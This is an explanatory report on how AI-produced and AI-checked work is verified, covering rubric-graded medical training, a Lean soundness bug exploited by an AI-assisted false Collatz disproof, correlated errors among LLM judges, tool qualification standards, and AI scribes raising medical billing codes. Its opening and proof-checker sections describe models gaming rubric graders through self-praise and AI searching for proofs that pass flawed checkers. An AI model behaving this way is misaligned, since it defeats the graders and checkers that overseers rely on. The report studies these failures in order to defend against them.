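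In the same study, the model did better in medicine when it learned by imitating example answers, with no rubric reward. Appropriateness rose to 66.3, and coverage was about as high as with ProRubric. But imitation also lowered the model's accuracy on MedQA from 65.2% to 59.5%.

Other fixes target particular tricks. *ConRub-Med* (2026) subtracts points for incorrect content instead of just withholding credit. This lowered the training reward from about 0.79 to 0.75 but raised the average result on medical tests from 49.3 to 51.5. *OPD Before RL* (2026) addresses answers that earn points by claiming to be correct or to satisfy the rubric, a tactic related to the self-praise researchers noticed in 2025. Its grader must quote the text that meets each criterion, and cannot award credit if the quotation is missing or is only a heading. Scores fell when the researchers regraded suspect answers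 this way.

Developers can also stop training before the damage grows. Mahmoud and colleagues have the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measure how much less likely those answers would have been without it. This gap shrinks as the model learns what the rubric rewards. With the weak grader, the gap stopped shrinking at about the point where the panel's scores peaked, although the training grader's scores kept rising. With the stronger grader, the gap kept shrinking to the end, so developers relying on it would not have been warned that the panel preferred the untrained model's answers when judging without the rubric.

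## Who verifies the verifiers?

A hospital that relies on a verifier, or a developer who trains a model on its verdicts, needs a reason to trust it. A program that checks breach letters can fail because its encoded rules differ from the regulation, because someone entered false facts, or because a bug makes it pass a letter that its own specification rules out.

Formal proof works best against faulty software, and it can also expose some mistakes in how the law is encoded. A solver can prove that no letter both passes and fails, or that no letter sent after day 60 passes unless the record shows a police hold. But an encoding can have both properties and still misstate the law, and no proof can show that the recorded facts are true.

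The proof also needs checking, and another program does that.

### A false proof that passed two checkers

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs that a computer can check. People also use it to prove that software behaves as specified. A comparatively small part of Lean, the kernel, checks whether each step of a proof follows. A proof can therefore come from anyone, including an AI system, and a reader only has to trust the kernel.

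On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture holds that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. Lean's kernel accepted the disproof, and so did a week-old version of nanoda, the main independent checker.

The disproof was invalid. Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator, explained in a postmortem that the kernel was missing a check. The flaw was in the program, not in the logic behind it. On July 28, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a plain falsehood and reported it, and the developers pushed a fix an hour later.

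A proof of one false statement is serious because it makes every other statement provable too. Until the fix, a dishonest supplier could have "proved" that its scheduling software never misses the 60-day limit, whatever the software did. Honest users were in little danger, since Lean's ordinary interface would have caught the faulty step.

Nanoda didn't have the kernel's flaw, but it had an unrelated one, which its developers had fixed about a week before Gopinathan's report. The disproof needed both flaws, so an up-to-date nanoda would have rejected it. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report of nanoda's bug. A third checker, lean4lean, shared the kernel's flaw because its developers had ported that part from the official code.

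Other flaws came to light in the same weeks. The release notes for *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) credit Patrick Hulin with finding one with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. Anyone able to exploit it could already have deceived Lean by cruder means. By August 10, when *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) came out, the developers had fixed three more soundness bugs. One of them could have affected Lean's recommended procedure for checking untrusted proofs, unless the user also ran an independent checker.

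Nearly all programs like Lean, called proof assistants, have had soundness bugs in earlier versions, including Rocq (formerly Coq). Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, responded to the Collatz case in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a post on his blog Machine Logic. He noted that Isabelle had also had soundness bugs and that a new one could turn up any day.

### Small kernels and independent checkers

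These cases support keeping the kernel small, because every feature inside it is another place where a mistake could make any theorem provable. A mistake elsewhere in the system usually produces a proof that the kernel rejects.

They also support running several checkers, provided different people wrote them from scratch and keep them up to date. Even then, two checkers protect better against accidents than against a deliberate search. Two programmers rarely make mistakes that let the same invalid proof through. But an AI system that can try thousands of proofs can look for one that passes both checkers, much as a model in training finds whatever its grader overlooks. Defenders can also use AI to run the same search first.

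Lean Kernel Arena, a public site that tests proof checkers, listed results for 36 checkers in late November 2026. The official kernel rejected all 97 invalid proofs in the test set, while nine other checkers each accepted between one and six. The test set can contain only tricks that somebody has already thought of, so a perfect score doesn't rule out an unknown flaw.

*Validating a Lean Proof*, in the Lean Language Reference, recommends a tool called comparator for proofs from untrusted sources. The manual puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same category as deliberate attempts to mislead. A trusted person first writes the exact statement to be proved, which for the scheduling software would be that no letter goes out after day 60. After the supplier submits a proof, comparator checks that it proves that statement rather than a similar-looking one, that it adds no assumptions of its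 own, and that every checker in use accepts it.

According to the manual, this still requires trust in the soundness of Lean's logic, comparator itself, the isolated environment where it runs the supplier's code, and the absence of a bug that affects all the checkers at once. The manual also lists human error in the statement as a risk, because Lean can show that someone has proved a statement, but "not whether it is the intended statement".

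A correct proof can also leave out the part of a system that fails. A blog post from April 2026, *who watches the watchers*, describes a memory error that a malformed file could trigger in a program with a formal proof. The error was in code that Lean supplies for reading files, and the proof didn't cover that code.

Amazon's cloud business AWS deals with a similar gap in Cedar, a language for rules about who may access what. According to the Lean project's website, AWS wrote a model of Cedar in Lean and proved security properties of the model. Customers use separate production code, so AWS runs the model and the code on the same inputs and compares the results, a method called differential testing. A hospital could do the same with its disclosure rules, using a slow, proved version to test a fast one, but the test would miss an error if both versions contained the same misreading of HIPAA.

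### Testing an encoding against the text

Regulations are written in ordinary language, so people have to test whether an encoding matches them. These tests matter because reviewers found only about 55% of the encoded NICE lung cancer rules and 80% of the encoded diabetes drug rules correct.

An easy first test is to translate the code back into prose. Someone who hasn't seen the regulation describes what the program does, and a lawyer compares that description with the regulation. For the subtraction program, the description would be "notify the patient within 60 days of discovery", and a lawyer would see at once that "without unreasonable delay" is missing.

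The test works less well when the code borrows the law's vocabulary. The GDPR encoding that limited "vital interests" to threats to life or physical integrity could be translated back as just "vital interests", which matches the regulation and hides the limit. A language model doing the translation might also recognise the regulation and describe the law instead of the code. Neutral names for the conditions, such as "condition 7", make both mistakes less likely.

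Experts can catch errors that are not obvious from a plain description, but they read the law differently. In *AIReg-Bench*, Marino, Hunter and colleagues (2026) had legal experts judge 120 invented descriptions of AI systems against articles of the EU AI Act. Three experts scored each description from 1 (very unlikely to comply) to 5 (very likely). Their agreement was 0.651 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. They gave one credit-scoring system scores of 1, 5 and 5.

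Much of the disagreement came from one harsh reviewer and one lenient one, and without them agreement rises to 0.786. These experts were judging compliance, not reviewing code, but a reviewer who checks code against an article has to interpret the article in the same way. So an encoding approved by a single expert may reflect how strict that expert is.

Test cases avoid some of this trouble, since experts usually agree more easily on a concrete case than on a formula. Useful cases lie at the edges of a rule. For breach letters, these include a notice sent on day 60, a notice sent on day 61 and a police hold that ends after the deadline. Testers also need to check that their cases reach every rule. The 20 patient cases triggered only 64% of the pancreatic cancer rules.

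A program can pass every test and still make mistakes. If its true error rate is *e*, the chance that it gets *n* randomly chosen cases right is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. With 500 cases, this chance is 5% when *e* is about 0.6%. So after 500 correct answers, a tester can be 95% confident only that the error rate is below about 0.6%, which would still allow up to 6,000 mistakes in a million letters. This holds only if the test cases resemble the real ones.

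Testers can estimate how many errors their checks miss by planting some. They might change 60 days to 90, delete an exception or replace an "and" with an "or", then count how many of the altered programs the test cases or reviewers catch. Suppose they plant 50 errors and reviewers find 45 of them, along with 18 real ones. If real errors are as easy to find as planted ones, the reviewers have found about 90% of the real errors too, so the encoding started with about 20 and about two remain.

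That assumption is probably optimistic, because testers can plant only the kinds of error they can imagine. *Iterative Audit Convergence in LLM-Managed Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports a test of this kind on a specification for a group of AI agents. Models from several developers found nearly all the planted defects without an answer key. Grok missed an outdated reference in all three of its runs, while models from three other developers caught it every time. A small Gemini model consistently missed a different defect. A mixed group of models would have found every planted defect here, but the specification was small and each defect had a definite answer.

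Another approach is to have two teams encode the same law separately, run both programs on thousands of cases, and send every difference in the results to a lawyer. Each difference reveals a mistake in at least one program or a place where the law is open to interpretation. Comparing results is more useful than comparing the rules line by line, because two correct encodings can look quite different. However, this method misses mistakes that both teams make, because the programs then give the same result.

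Sometimes the fault is in the rules themselves. Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*, looked for contradictions in OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public document on how its models should behave. They kept the rules in ordinary language, arguing that formal languages blur distinctions like the one between "must" and "should". A language model sorted 405 rules into related groups and reported that two rules contradicted each other only if it could describe a situation in which no behaviour would satisfy both.

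The model reported 13 contradictions, and the researchers confirmed five. In one, a user asks for comments in code that contains a syntax error. One rule forbids changes the user didn't request, and another requires the code to run. Checking 13 reports takes people far less time than comparing more than 80,000 pairs of rules, but the result doesn't show how many contradictions the model missed.

### When models check models

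Human review is slow, so developers often use a second language model to check the first. This helps less if both models miss the same errors.

Suppose one verifier misses a share *p*₁ of errors and another misses a share *p*₂. If their misses are independent, together they miss a share *p*₁*p*₂. Two such verifiers that each miss 5% of errors would together miss 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%.

If the misses are correlated, the shared figure is higher. Let *X* be 1 when the first verifier misses an error and 0 otherwise, and define *Y* in the same way for the second. The share that both miss is the average of *XY*. The covariance of *X* and *Y* is this average minus *p*₁*p*₂, and the correlation ρ is the covariance divided by the two standard deviations, √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)) and √(*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)). Rearranging gives:

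- share both miss = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

With 5% for both verifiers and a correlation of 0.5, this is 0.0025 + 0.5 × 0.0475, or about 2.6%, roughly ten times the figure for independent verifiers. The table shows how the result changes with the correlation.

| Correlation | Errors both verifiers miss | Share of the first verifier's misses that the second also misses |
|---|---|---|
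| 0 | 0.25% | 5% |
| 0.33 | 1.8% | 36% |
| 0.46 | 2.4% | 49% |
| 0.5 | 2.6% | 53% |
| 0.6 | 3.1% | 62% |
| 1 | 5% | 100% |

The values 0.33, 0.46 and 0.6 come from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), which tested nine models from seven developers. In the main experiment, the models read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The reference answer was the majority view of 100 people. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.39. It reached 0.60 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which come from different companies. The average ranged from 0.33 to 0.46 across other tasks and prompts and was highest when the models reasoned step by step.

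Kohli converts the average correlation between judges into a number of effective votes. For *k* judges with an average correlation *r*, the formula is *k* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*), so nine judges at 0.39 are equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. At that correlation, adding more judges can never raise the total above 1 ÷ *r*, or about 2.6. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% expected for independent judges of the same accuracy.

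Some of these "errors" may be defensible readings, since the people also disagreed about many of the sentences. But even where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models were worth only 2.7 votes. The models also erred on about a third of all items, so applying their correlations to verifiers that miss 5% gives only a rough estimate.

Models also tend to share mistakes on legal questions. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote often failed to select that answer. A few of the hardest questions relied on documents the models hadn't seen, so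 flaws in the test caused some of the shared errors.

Verifiers can also make the same mistake because they are given the same input. *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors* (2026) examines four systems that search companies' annual reports for limits set by their lenders, such as a maximum level of debt. When all four reported a limit, other models that read the full reports confirmed it in 138 of 140 cases. When all four reported no limit, the models that read the full reports found one in 16 of 220 cases, or 7%. None of the 16 cases involved the systems simply overlooking a clause in the material they were given, so a fifth model given the same material would probably not have helped.

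The problem may grow as models improve. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) compared 130 models and found that more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that errors were more correlated among more accurate models, and among models from the same developer.

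Choosing the least similar models doesn't necessarily solve this. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) found that some less correlated pairs accepted more of the same false claims because the individual verifiers were weaker. For example, if two verifiers each miss 15% of errors and have a correlation of only 0.1, 3.5% of errors get past both, compared with 2.6% for the stronger pair with a correlation of 0.5.

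A second review by a different model still adds somewhat more new findings than a second run of the same model. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) compared the problems that pairs of reviewers reported. Two reviews by the same model had 52% of their combined findings in common, while reviews by different models had 37% to 46% in common. These figures cover only what reviewers found, so they don't directly measure the errors that both missed.

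Models can also err in the same direction. In the AI Act experiment, OpenAI's o3 mini gave a higher compliance score than the middle expert in 54% of cases and a lower one in under 2%. Two lenient models would tend to pass the same borderline work. Asking GPT-4o to be harsh reduced its leniency but made its scores less accurate overall. Not every model had this bias. Gemini 2.5 Pro came within a point of the middle expert's score in 113 of 120 cases.

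A language model may be better paired with a verifier that fails for different reasons. The subtraction program never misreads a letter's tone, and a model that reads the whole file might flag a discovery date that the program would accept. This advantage shrinks if the same model wrote the program, as in systems like Code-as-Auditor, where models write encodings and help check them. People could also serve as verifiers. Kohli estimates that ten human annotators are worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, about twice as many as the nine models.

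### How aviation and medicine qualify their tools

Regulated industries had to decide when to trust a checking program long before language models existed. In aviation, developers follow DO-178C, the main standard for software on aircraft, and its companion DO-330, which covers the tools they use to build and test that software. The standards body RTCA published both in 2011. A tool needs qualification if developers use it to skip, shorten or automate a required step and don't check its output by other means.

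The amount of evidence required depends on the damage the tool could do. DO-178C grades aircraft software from level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to level D, where the effects would be minor. The table gives the qualification level for each kind of tool, from 1 (most demanding) to 5 (least).

| What the tool could do wrong | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert an error into the aircraft's software | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
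| Miss an error, when developers also use its results to drop other checks | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Miss an error, when it replaces only the check it automates | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

At level 5, developers specify what the tool must do in their project and show that it does so in the environment where they will use it. The more demanding levels also require evidence about how the tool's makers designed, built and tested it. Qualification applies to a particular use. A team that installs a new version, or uses the tool for a new purpose, must work out what the change affects and repeat the relevant tests.

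A hospital could apply the same reasoning to a program that checks breach letters. If privacy staff still read every letter, an error in the program does limited harm. If the hospital stops reading letters that the program passes, it should demand much stronger evidence that the program works, even though the program hasn't changed. A model that writes the letters would need even more evidence, since it can introduce errors as well as miss them. If a supplier updates a verifier's model every few months, the hospital would have to repeat its tests just as often.

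The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) takes a similar approach in *Computer Software Assurance for Production and Quality System Software*, guidance for medical device makers that it finalised in September 2025. The guidance covers software that manufacturers use to make devices and manage quality, such as a program that inspects parts or tracks complaints, but not software inside the devices.

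Under this guidance, a manufacturer first states what the software is for, then assesses whether a failure could lead to a quality problem that foreseeably endangers patients. If it could, the manufacturer should test more rigorously, for example with written steps and expected results. For lower risks, testers can explore the software without a script and look for faults where they expect them. The manufacturer records the intended use, the risk, the tests, any problems and the conclusion.

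Both approaches make trust in a tool depend on how it is used and on the consequences of failure. But they test the tool against written requirements. A program that perfectly enforces a 60-day limit could qualify under either, even if the people who wrote its requirements left out "without unreasonable delay".

### Where the regress stops

Each check on a verifier relies on something else that could be wrong, so the chain of checks has to end with something people accept without a further check of the same kind.

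Part of the difficulty in verifying a proof checker is mathematical. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that a consistent formal system capable of basic arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. Mathematicians therefore trust Lean's logic for reasons outside it, such as its relation to other well-studied systems and experts' failure to find a contradiction. The software also needs verifying, and Lean's developers now ship two kernels that themselves have formal proofs. In the November tests, neither accepted an invalid proof, though each gave no result for three. The proofs about the kernels also need a checker, so trust in the kernels still rests partly on readable code and on separate programs that give the same result.

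Whoever has authority over the law has the final say on whether an encoding of it is correct. Experts can agree on a reading and still be wrong if a court later rejects it. A hospital can therefore keep a list of the interpretations in its program, with the name of the person who approved each one, so that its staff know what to change after a ruling.

Checking facts ultimately depends on evidence from outside the database. The billing clerk's email of March 1 could show that the privacy office entered the wrong discovery date, but only if someone has a reason to look for it.

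## What happens when AI meets the written rules better than people did?

A verifier can apply a rule correctly to true facts and still pass work that doesn't serve the rule's purpose. Purposes are hard to test, so regulators usually write down a proxy that is easier to check and tends to go along with the purpose. The 60-day limit is a proxy for warning patients in time to protect themselves. Once people or AI systems work to satisfy a proxy, meeting it may no longer mean that the purpose is met.

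Economists call this Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart of the Bank of England. In 1975 he observed that a statistical relationship tends to break down once a government relies on it for control. Reward hacking in AI training is another example.

In law, creative compliance means following the letter of a rule while defeating its purpose. The legal scholars Doreen McBarnet and Christopher Whelan studied companies that borrowed through a separate business designed to fall just outside the legal definition of a subsidiary. This kept the debt out of the parent company's accounts without breaking any rule.

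Volkswagen went beyond creative compliance and committed fraud, using software that American law bans. Regulators tested diesel cars in a laboratory, using a fixed driving routine as a proxy for driving on the road. Volkswagen's software recognised the test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, and ran the emission controls fully only then. On the road, some cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The cars kept passing the laboratory test, and the deception came to light only after researchers measured exhaust on real roads.

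A rule's effects can also drift from its purpose without anyone looking for a loophole. People who set rules and prices get used to how thoroughly others do the paperwork. If AI does it more thoroughly, the results change even though the rule stays the same. This may be happening in American medical billing.

### From conversation to payment

An AI scribe is software that listens to a doctor's conversation with a patient and drafts the note for the doctor to review and sign. Trilliant Health's *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing Warrants Examination* cites a study of 263 clinicians in which burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days with a scribe.

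The note also determines what the insurer pays. Each office visit gets a billing code, from level 1 for the simplest to level 5 for the most complex. Since 2021 the level has depended on either the total time the doctor spends on the visit that day or the complexity of the doctor's decisions. Complexity has three elements: the problems the doctor addresses, the information they review, and the risk of the treatment. A visit qualifies for a level if it reaches that level on two of the three.

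Suppose a doctor sees a patient with high blood pressure and diabetes for 15 minutes, finds both conditions stable and decides to continue both prescriptions. At the end of a long day, the doctor might type a line about the blood pressure and leave out the diabetes, while an AI scribe would record both.

| | Doctor's own note | AI-drafted note |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions assessed | High blood pressure | High blood pressure, diabetes |
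| Complexity of the problems | Low | Moderate |
| Information reviewed | Minimal | Minimal |
| Risk (prescription decisions) | Moderate | Moderate |
| Level reached on two elements | 3 | 4 |
| Payment | $100 | $130 |

The payments are illustrative figures that Allison Oakes, Trilliant's chief research officer, gave in Healthcare Innovation's *What's the Link Between Ambient Scribes and Increased Coding Intensity?* The patient had the same conversation and treatment in both cases.

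Level 4 is the correct code for this visit, and the doctor's own note understated the work. But suppose the patient had only mentioned her diabetes in passing, and the software wrote that the doctor had assessed it. The note would look the same, and a program that checked the code against the note would pass it, because the error would be in the note itself.

Bobby DuPre, a medical informatics chief at the hospital group FMOL Health, says the first situation is common. He told Advisory Board (2026) that burnt-out doctors often write just enough to justify a level 3 bill when the visit might have qualified for level 4 or 5. He said scribes also suggest codes a doctor might have left out and free up time for more visits.

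For a hospital stay, by contrast, insurers generally pay a fixed amount based on the patient's diagnosis-related group (DRG). Many groups have higher-paying tiers for patients with complications or other illnesses, so one extra diagnosis in the record can raise the payment for the whole stay.

### Evidence from doctors' visits

Coding intensity is the average severity or complexity of the billing codes submitted for a group of patients. Trilliant measured it at six large health systems that had announced they were adopting AI scribes. The table shows the share of visits billed at level 4 or 5.

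| Health system | New patients, 2018 | New patients, 2024 | Established patients, 2018 | Established patients, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 51.3% | 64.8% | 59.8% | 67.2% |
| B | 42.9% | 57.6% | 40.9% | 52.7% |
| C | 60.5% | 80.0% | 65.3% | 72.9% |
| D | 44.5% | 63.7% | 50.4% | 60.2% |
| E | 47.5% | 67.0% | 56.6% | 64.6% |
| F | 43.7% | 60.2% | 47.8% | 57.7% |

The share rose everywhere, by about 13 to 20 percentage points for new patients and 7 to 12 for established ones. But the study has no comparison group of systems without scribes, and most of the study period came before scribes were common. The billing rules also changed partway through the period, in 2021. Before then, a visit's level depended more on how fully the doctor documented the patient's history and physical examination.

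Coding levels were also rising elsewhere. Trilliant's earlier research found that the share of established patients' visits to physicians' offices coded as level 4 grew from 38.5% to 45.0% between 2018 and 2023. That 6.5-point rise isn't directly comparable with the increase at the six systems, because it covers one code and a shorter period, but it suggests that much of their increase would have happened without scribes.

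*Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity* (Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of scribes. The researchers work at the University of California San Francisco, whose health system began offering scribes to its doctors in August 2023. They compared 698 doctors who accepted with 867 who didn't, before and after adoption, across 1.2 million visits. The two groups' billing had followed similar trends before adoption.

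The researchers measured billing in relative value units, which Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, converts into dollars. Scribe users billed 0.04 more units per visit and 1.81 more per week than the other doctors, partly because they saw 0.8 more patients a week. At Medicare's 2025 rates, the weekly gain is worth $3,044 a year per doctor, and the gain per visit is about $1.30. If moving a visit up one billing level adds $30, moving up roughly 4 in every 100 visits would produce that $1.30 average gain. Doctors chose whether to use a scribe, so other differences between the groups could explain some of the gap in billing.

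Individual health systems and vendors report larger gains. *AI scribes, billing tools drive up healthcare costs* (Bruce, 2026) describes one system that gained $1,004 per clinician per month, about four times the San Francisco figure.

### Evidence from hospital stays

The most detailed case against the hospitals comes from Blue Health Intelligence, a data company. The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, a federation of health insurers, owns the company together with some of its member insurers (BenefitsPRO, 2026). The company's study, *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability* (Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues, 2026), used claims from April 2022 to March 2025 for hospital patients with private Blue Cross or Blue Shield cover.

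Across plans with about 62 million members, inpatient costs per member rose about 9% from 2023 to 2024. The study attributes about a fifth of that increase, or 1.8 percentage points, to higher coding intensity without a matching increase in care.

The researchers estimated the cost of coding intensity by comparing actual spending in 2024–2025 with what it would have been if the share of stays coded as complex had remained at its 2022–2023 level. This removes the effect of rising prices, but if hospitals were treating sicker patients, the added cost of their care would also be counted as coding intensity.

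Hospitals argue that this is what happened. The American Hospital Association's *Fact Sheet* (2026) points out that the population is ageing and that simpler treatments have moved out of hospital, leaving sicker patients in the beds. It reports that a standard measure of how sick hospital patients are rose by about 5% between 2019 and 2024. But that measure is calculated from hospitals' codes, so it can't show whether the patients or the coding changed.

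Wennberg and colleagues question whether sicker patients explain the whole rise, partly because growth was uneven across hospitals. At the 10% of hospitals with the fastest growth, the share of stays coded as complex rose from 46.8% to 59.8%, while at the rest it rose from 51.2% to 55.4%. Selecting the fastest-growing hospitals guarantees some gap in growth, and because these hospitals started lower, part of their growth could be catching up. But they ended 4.4 points above the others, which catching up doesn't explain.

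The other reason comes from maternity care. Heavy bleeding after birth can cause anaemia, a shortage of red blood cells, and doctors often treat it with a blood transfusion. The researchers compared hospitals where coding of this diagnosis had grown by at least 30% with the rest:

| Share of maternity stays | Fast-growing hospitals, 2022 | Fast-growing hospitals, 2025 | Other hospitals, 2022 | Other hospitals, 2025 |
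|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coded with anaemia | 4.0% | 12.3% | 7.9% | 8.2% |
| Given a transfusion | 0.8% | 1.2% | 1.1% | 1.1% |

At the fast-growing hospitals, anaemia diagnoses tripled while transfusions rose by only 0.4 points. These figures give some support to both sides. In 2022 the fast-growing hospitals recorded anaemia half as often as the others, which suggests they had been missing cases. By 2025 they recorded it one and a half times as often, with almost the same transfusion rate.

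Transfusions are also only a proxy for care. Shawn Stack of HFMA, an association of healthcare finance managers, argues in HFMA's *Payer study* (2026) that doctors manage many cases with iron, medication or monitoring. Keisha Downes, who oversees part of the billing process at the hospital group Beth Israel Lahey Health, says in Gale's *AI Coding Dispute Intensifies as Payers Challenge Rising Hospital Charges* (2026) that extra monitoring or a clinical evaluation is enough to justify recording a diagnosis under the coding guidelines.

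The strongest evidence of wrong codes comes from patients' charts. One Blue Cross plan audited maternity cases at a hospital system where anaemia coding had risen from 2.9% to 23.5% of maternity stays in two years. The plan and its own obstetrician found that fewer than 20% of the cases met established clinical criteria. But the plan chose an extreme example, has a financial interest in the result, and didn't publish the number of charts or the criteria.

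None of this shows how much AI contributed. Wennberg and colleagues grouped hospitals by how fast their coding grew and inferred AI's role from surveys, press releases and timing, without checking which hospitals used it. Coding intensity was already rising before AI scribes were common. HCC Buddy's *Coding intensity is climbing where AI documentation landed* (2026), a blog post by a company that sells coding tools, cites a federal inspector's finding that Medicare stays billed at the highest severity rose almost 20% from 2014 to 2019, while the average length of those stays fell.

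AI could still speed up the trend. In a newer analysis, the association estimates that more complex coding cost its member insurers an extra $942 million between 2023 and 2025. It attributes about 70% of that to secondary diagnoses, according to Bot Mutiny's *Blue Cross Blue Shield Group Says Hospital AI Coding Tools Helped Add* (2026). Some secondary diagnoses can rest on a single laboratory value, which software can find in every chart but a human coder might overlook.

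### Under-recorded work or inflated bills?

According to Axios, insurers and providers in a working group of the Peterson Health Technology Institute, a research organisation, agreed that coding has intensified. They disagree about what that means.

Trilliant, whose main customers are hospitals, thinks earlier bills were too low. Doctors may have written incomplete notes, or chosen a lower code for fear of the False Claims Act, which penalises overbilling the government. *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree* (LaPointe, 2026) reports that the companies that sell the tools also claim to be correcting years of under-documentation.

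Trilliant also argues that fraud is unlikely, because it would take a conspiracy among toolmakers or among doctors at unrelated health systems. But notes can overstate the work done even without a conspiracy. If several hospitals buy scribes from the same few vendors, and those vendors adjust their products to capture more revenue, the hospitals' bills will rise together even if every doctor is honest. Oakes herself allows for something like this in TechTarget's *How AI scribes are shifting coding intensity, reimbursement*, describing the tools as better at following the rules and "potentially pushing the envelope a little bit".

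Insurers object that they are paying more for the same care. This can be true even if every new code is correct. Suppose a clinic bills half of its 100 visits at $100 and half at $130, for a total of $11,500. It buys an AI scribe, and ten of the $100 visits, which always qualified for level 4, are now billed at $130. The total rises to $11,800, or 2.6% more, though nobody has broken a rule or treated a patient differently. The clinic can reasonably say that it had been giving away $300 of work, and the insurer can reply that it agreed to those fees when it expected a bill of $11,500.

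The written rules also allow some bills that many doctors would question. The official American guidelines for diagnosis codes let a coder rely on the doctor's statement that a patient has a condition, without checking it against clinical criteria. If software suggests "anaemia" from one low blood count and a busy doctor accepts it, the code can satisfy the guidelines even if a specialist would reject the diagnosis, and a program that checked those guidelines perfectly would pass the claim.

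Hannah Neprash, a health economist at the University of Minnesota, told a conference in March that the truth is "probably somewhere in between", according to HFMA. In their San Francisco study, Holmgren and colleagues found no increase in denied claims, but they caution that their data don't distinguish accurate coding from overbilling.

### Evidence that could settle the dispute

The most direct test would use the recordings. Dai, Kvedar and Polsky (2025), in *Policy brief*, propose random audits that compare the audio of a visit with the signed note. Independent coders could listen to a sample of visits and assign each a level without seeing the bill, while some doctors also wrote notes by hand for the same visits. If the coders' level matched the AI-drafted note and exceeded the handwritten one, earlier notes had under-recorded the work. If it matched the lower level in the handwritten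 note, the scribe was inflating the level. This would work only where hospitals keep the audio, and coders would miss any thinking the doctor did not say aloud.

For hospital diagnoses, laboratory results would help because billing doesn't affect them. Researchers could compare the blood counts of mothers coded with anaemia in 2022 and 2025. If hospitals had simply stopped missing cases, the newly coded mothers would have counts as low as those coded before. Higher counts would suggest that hospitals had started coding milder cases.

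A health system could measure how much of the change AI causes by giving AI scribes to randomly chosen doctors first and comparing their bills, treatments and patients' later health with those of doctors still waiting for them. Holmgren and colleagues call for randomised studies, and the University of Minnesota School of Public Health is leading a nationwide study of how scribes affect coding and spending.

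Even if complete evidence showed that the new codes are accurate, someone would still have to decide whether the same care should cost more because the record of it is fuller. Oakes asks whether the rules for choosing codes need to change now that AI is changing how doctors document visits.

### Automatic downcoding

Some insurers have responded by paying for a lower code than the doctor submitted, which is called downcoding. On October 1, 2025, Cigna, a large American insurer, began a policy of lowering some level 4 and 5 visits by one level. Cantrell (2025) explains in *Cigna's downcoding policy gets pushback from physician groups* that the policy targets doctors who, in Cigna's view, often bill these levels when the main diagnosis and other claim details suggest a simpler visit. Cigna paused the policy in California after doctors there questioned its legality.

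The claim contains much less information than the note. The American Academy of Family Physicians objects that the policy lets Cigna lower a code without reviewing the clinical documentation. In the example visit, the main diagnosis might be stable high blood pressure. A program that relied on that diagnosis could treat the visit as simple and cut the payment from $130 to $100, even though the note supports level 4. Neither an insurer's verifier nor a hospital's has the evidence needed to determine whether a bill is correct, so the insurer's can reject correct bills and the hospital's can pass inflated ones.

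Cigna's published figures show how many doctors its downcoding policy affects, but not how often its decisions are right. Cigna told the Texas Medical Association that more than 97% of providers would be unaffected (Pierce, 2025, *Cigna Clarifies Terms, Conditions of Its High-Level E/M Downcoding Policy*). The American Hospital Association says insurers often reverse such reductions on appeal, but gives no numbers.

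A reversal rate would be hard to interpret anyway. Doctors probably appeal their strongest cases, which would make the policy look worse than it is. They may also let many wrong reductions stand, because recovering $30 can cost more than $30 in staff time. Cigna initially required them to send the paperwork by fax. The American Medical Association also complained, in its *AMA Letter to Cigna on Evaluation and Management Claim Review program* (2025), that Cigna hadn't disclosed which details on a claim trigger a reduction. Publishing those details would help doctors contest mistakes, but doctors would also learn what to change on a claim to avoid a reduction.

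A doctor can ask to leave the programme after appealing five decisions, if the reviews find that at least 80% of the bills were correct. Five cases are too few to judge a doctor's accuracy reliably. If the five were a random sample and the reviewers made no mistakes, a doctor who bills correctly 80% of the time would have about a 26% chance of failing, and one who bills correctly half the time would have about a 19% chance of passing.

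Maryland regulators stopped the practice. The Maryland Insurance Administration's *Consent Order* (2026) records that Cigna confirmed changing codes on "their internal assessment only" and leaving doctors to appeal. The regulator found that this broke a state law on how insurers must respond to claims, and imposed an $80,000 penalty. Cigna also reprocessed all the affected claims. *Maryland orders Cigna to halt underpaying doctors or give cause* (Hille and Bazos, 2026) reports that the regulator didn't know how many claims were affected, and quotes Cigna as saying that the policy affects around 1% of the physicians in its national network.

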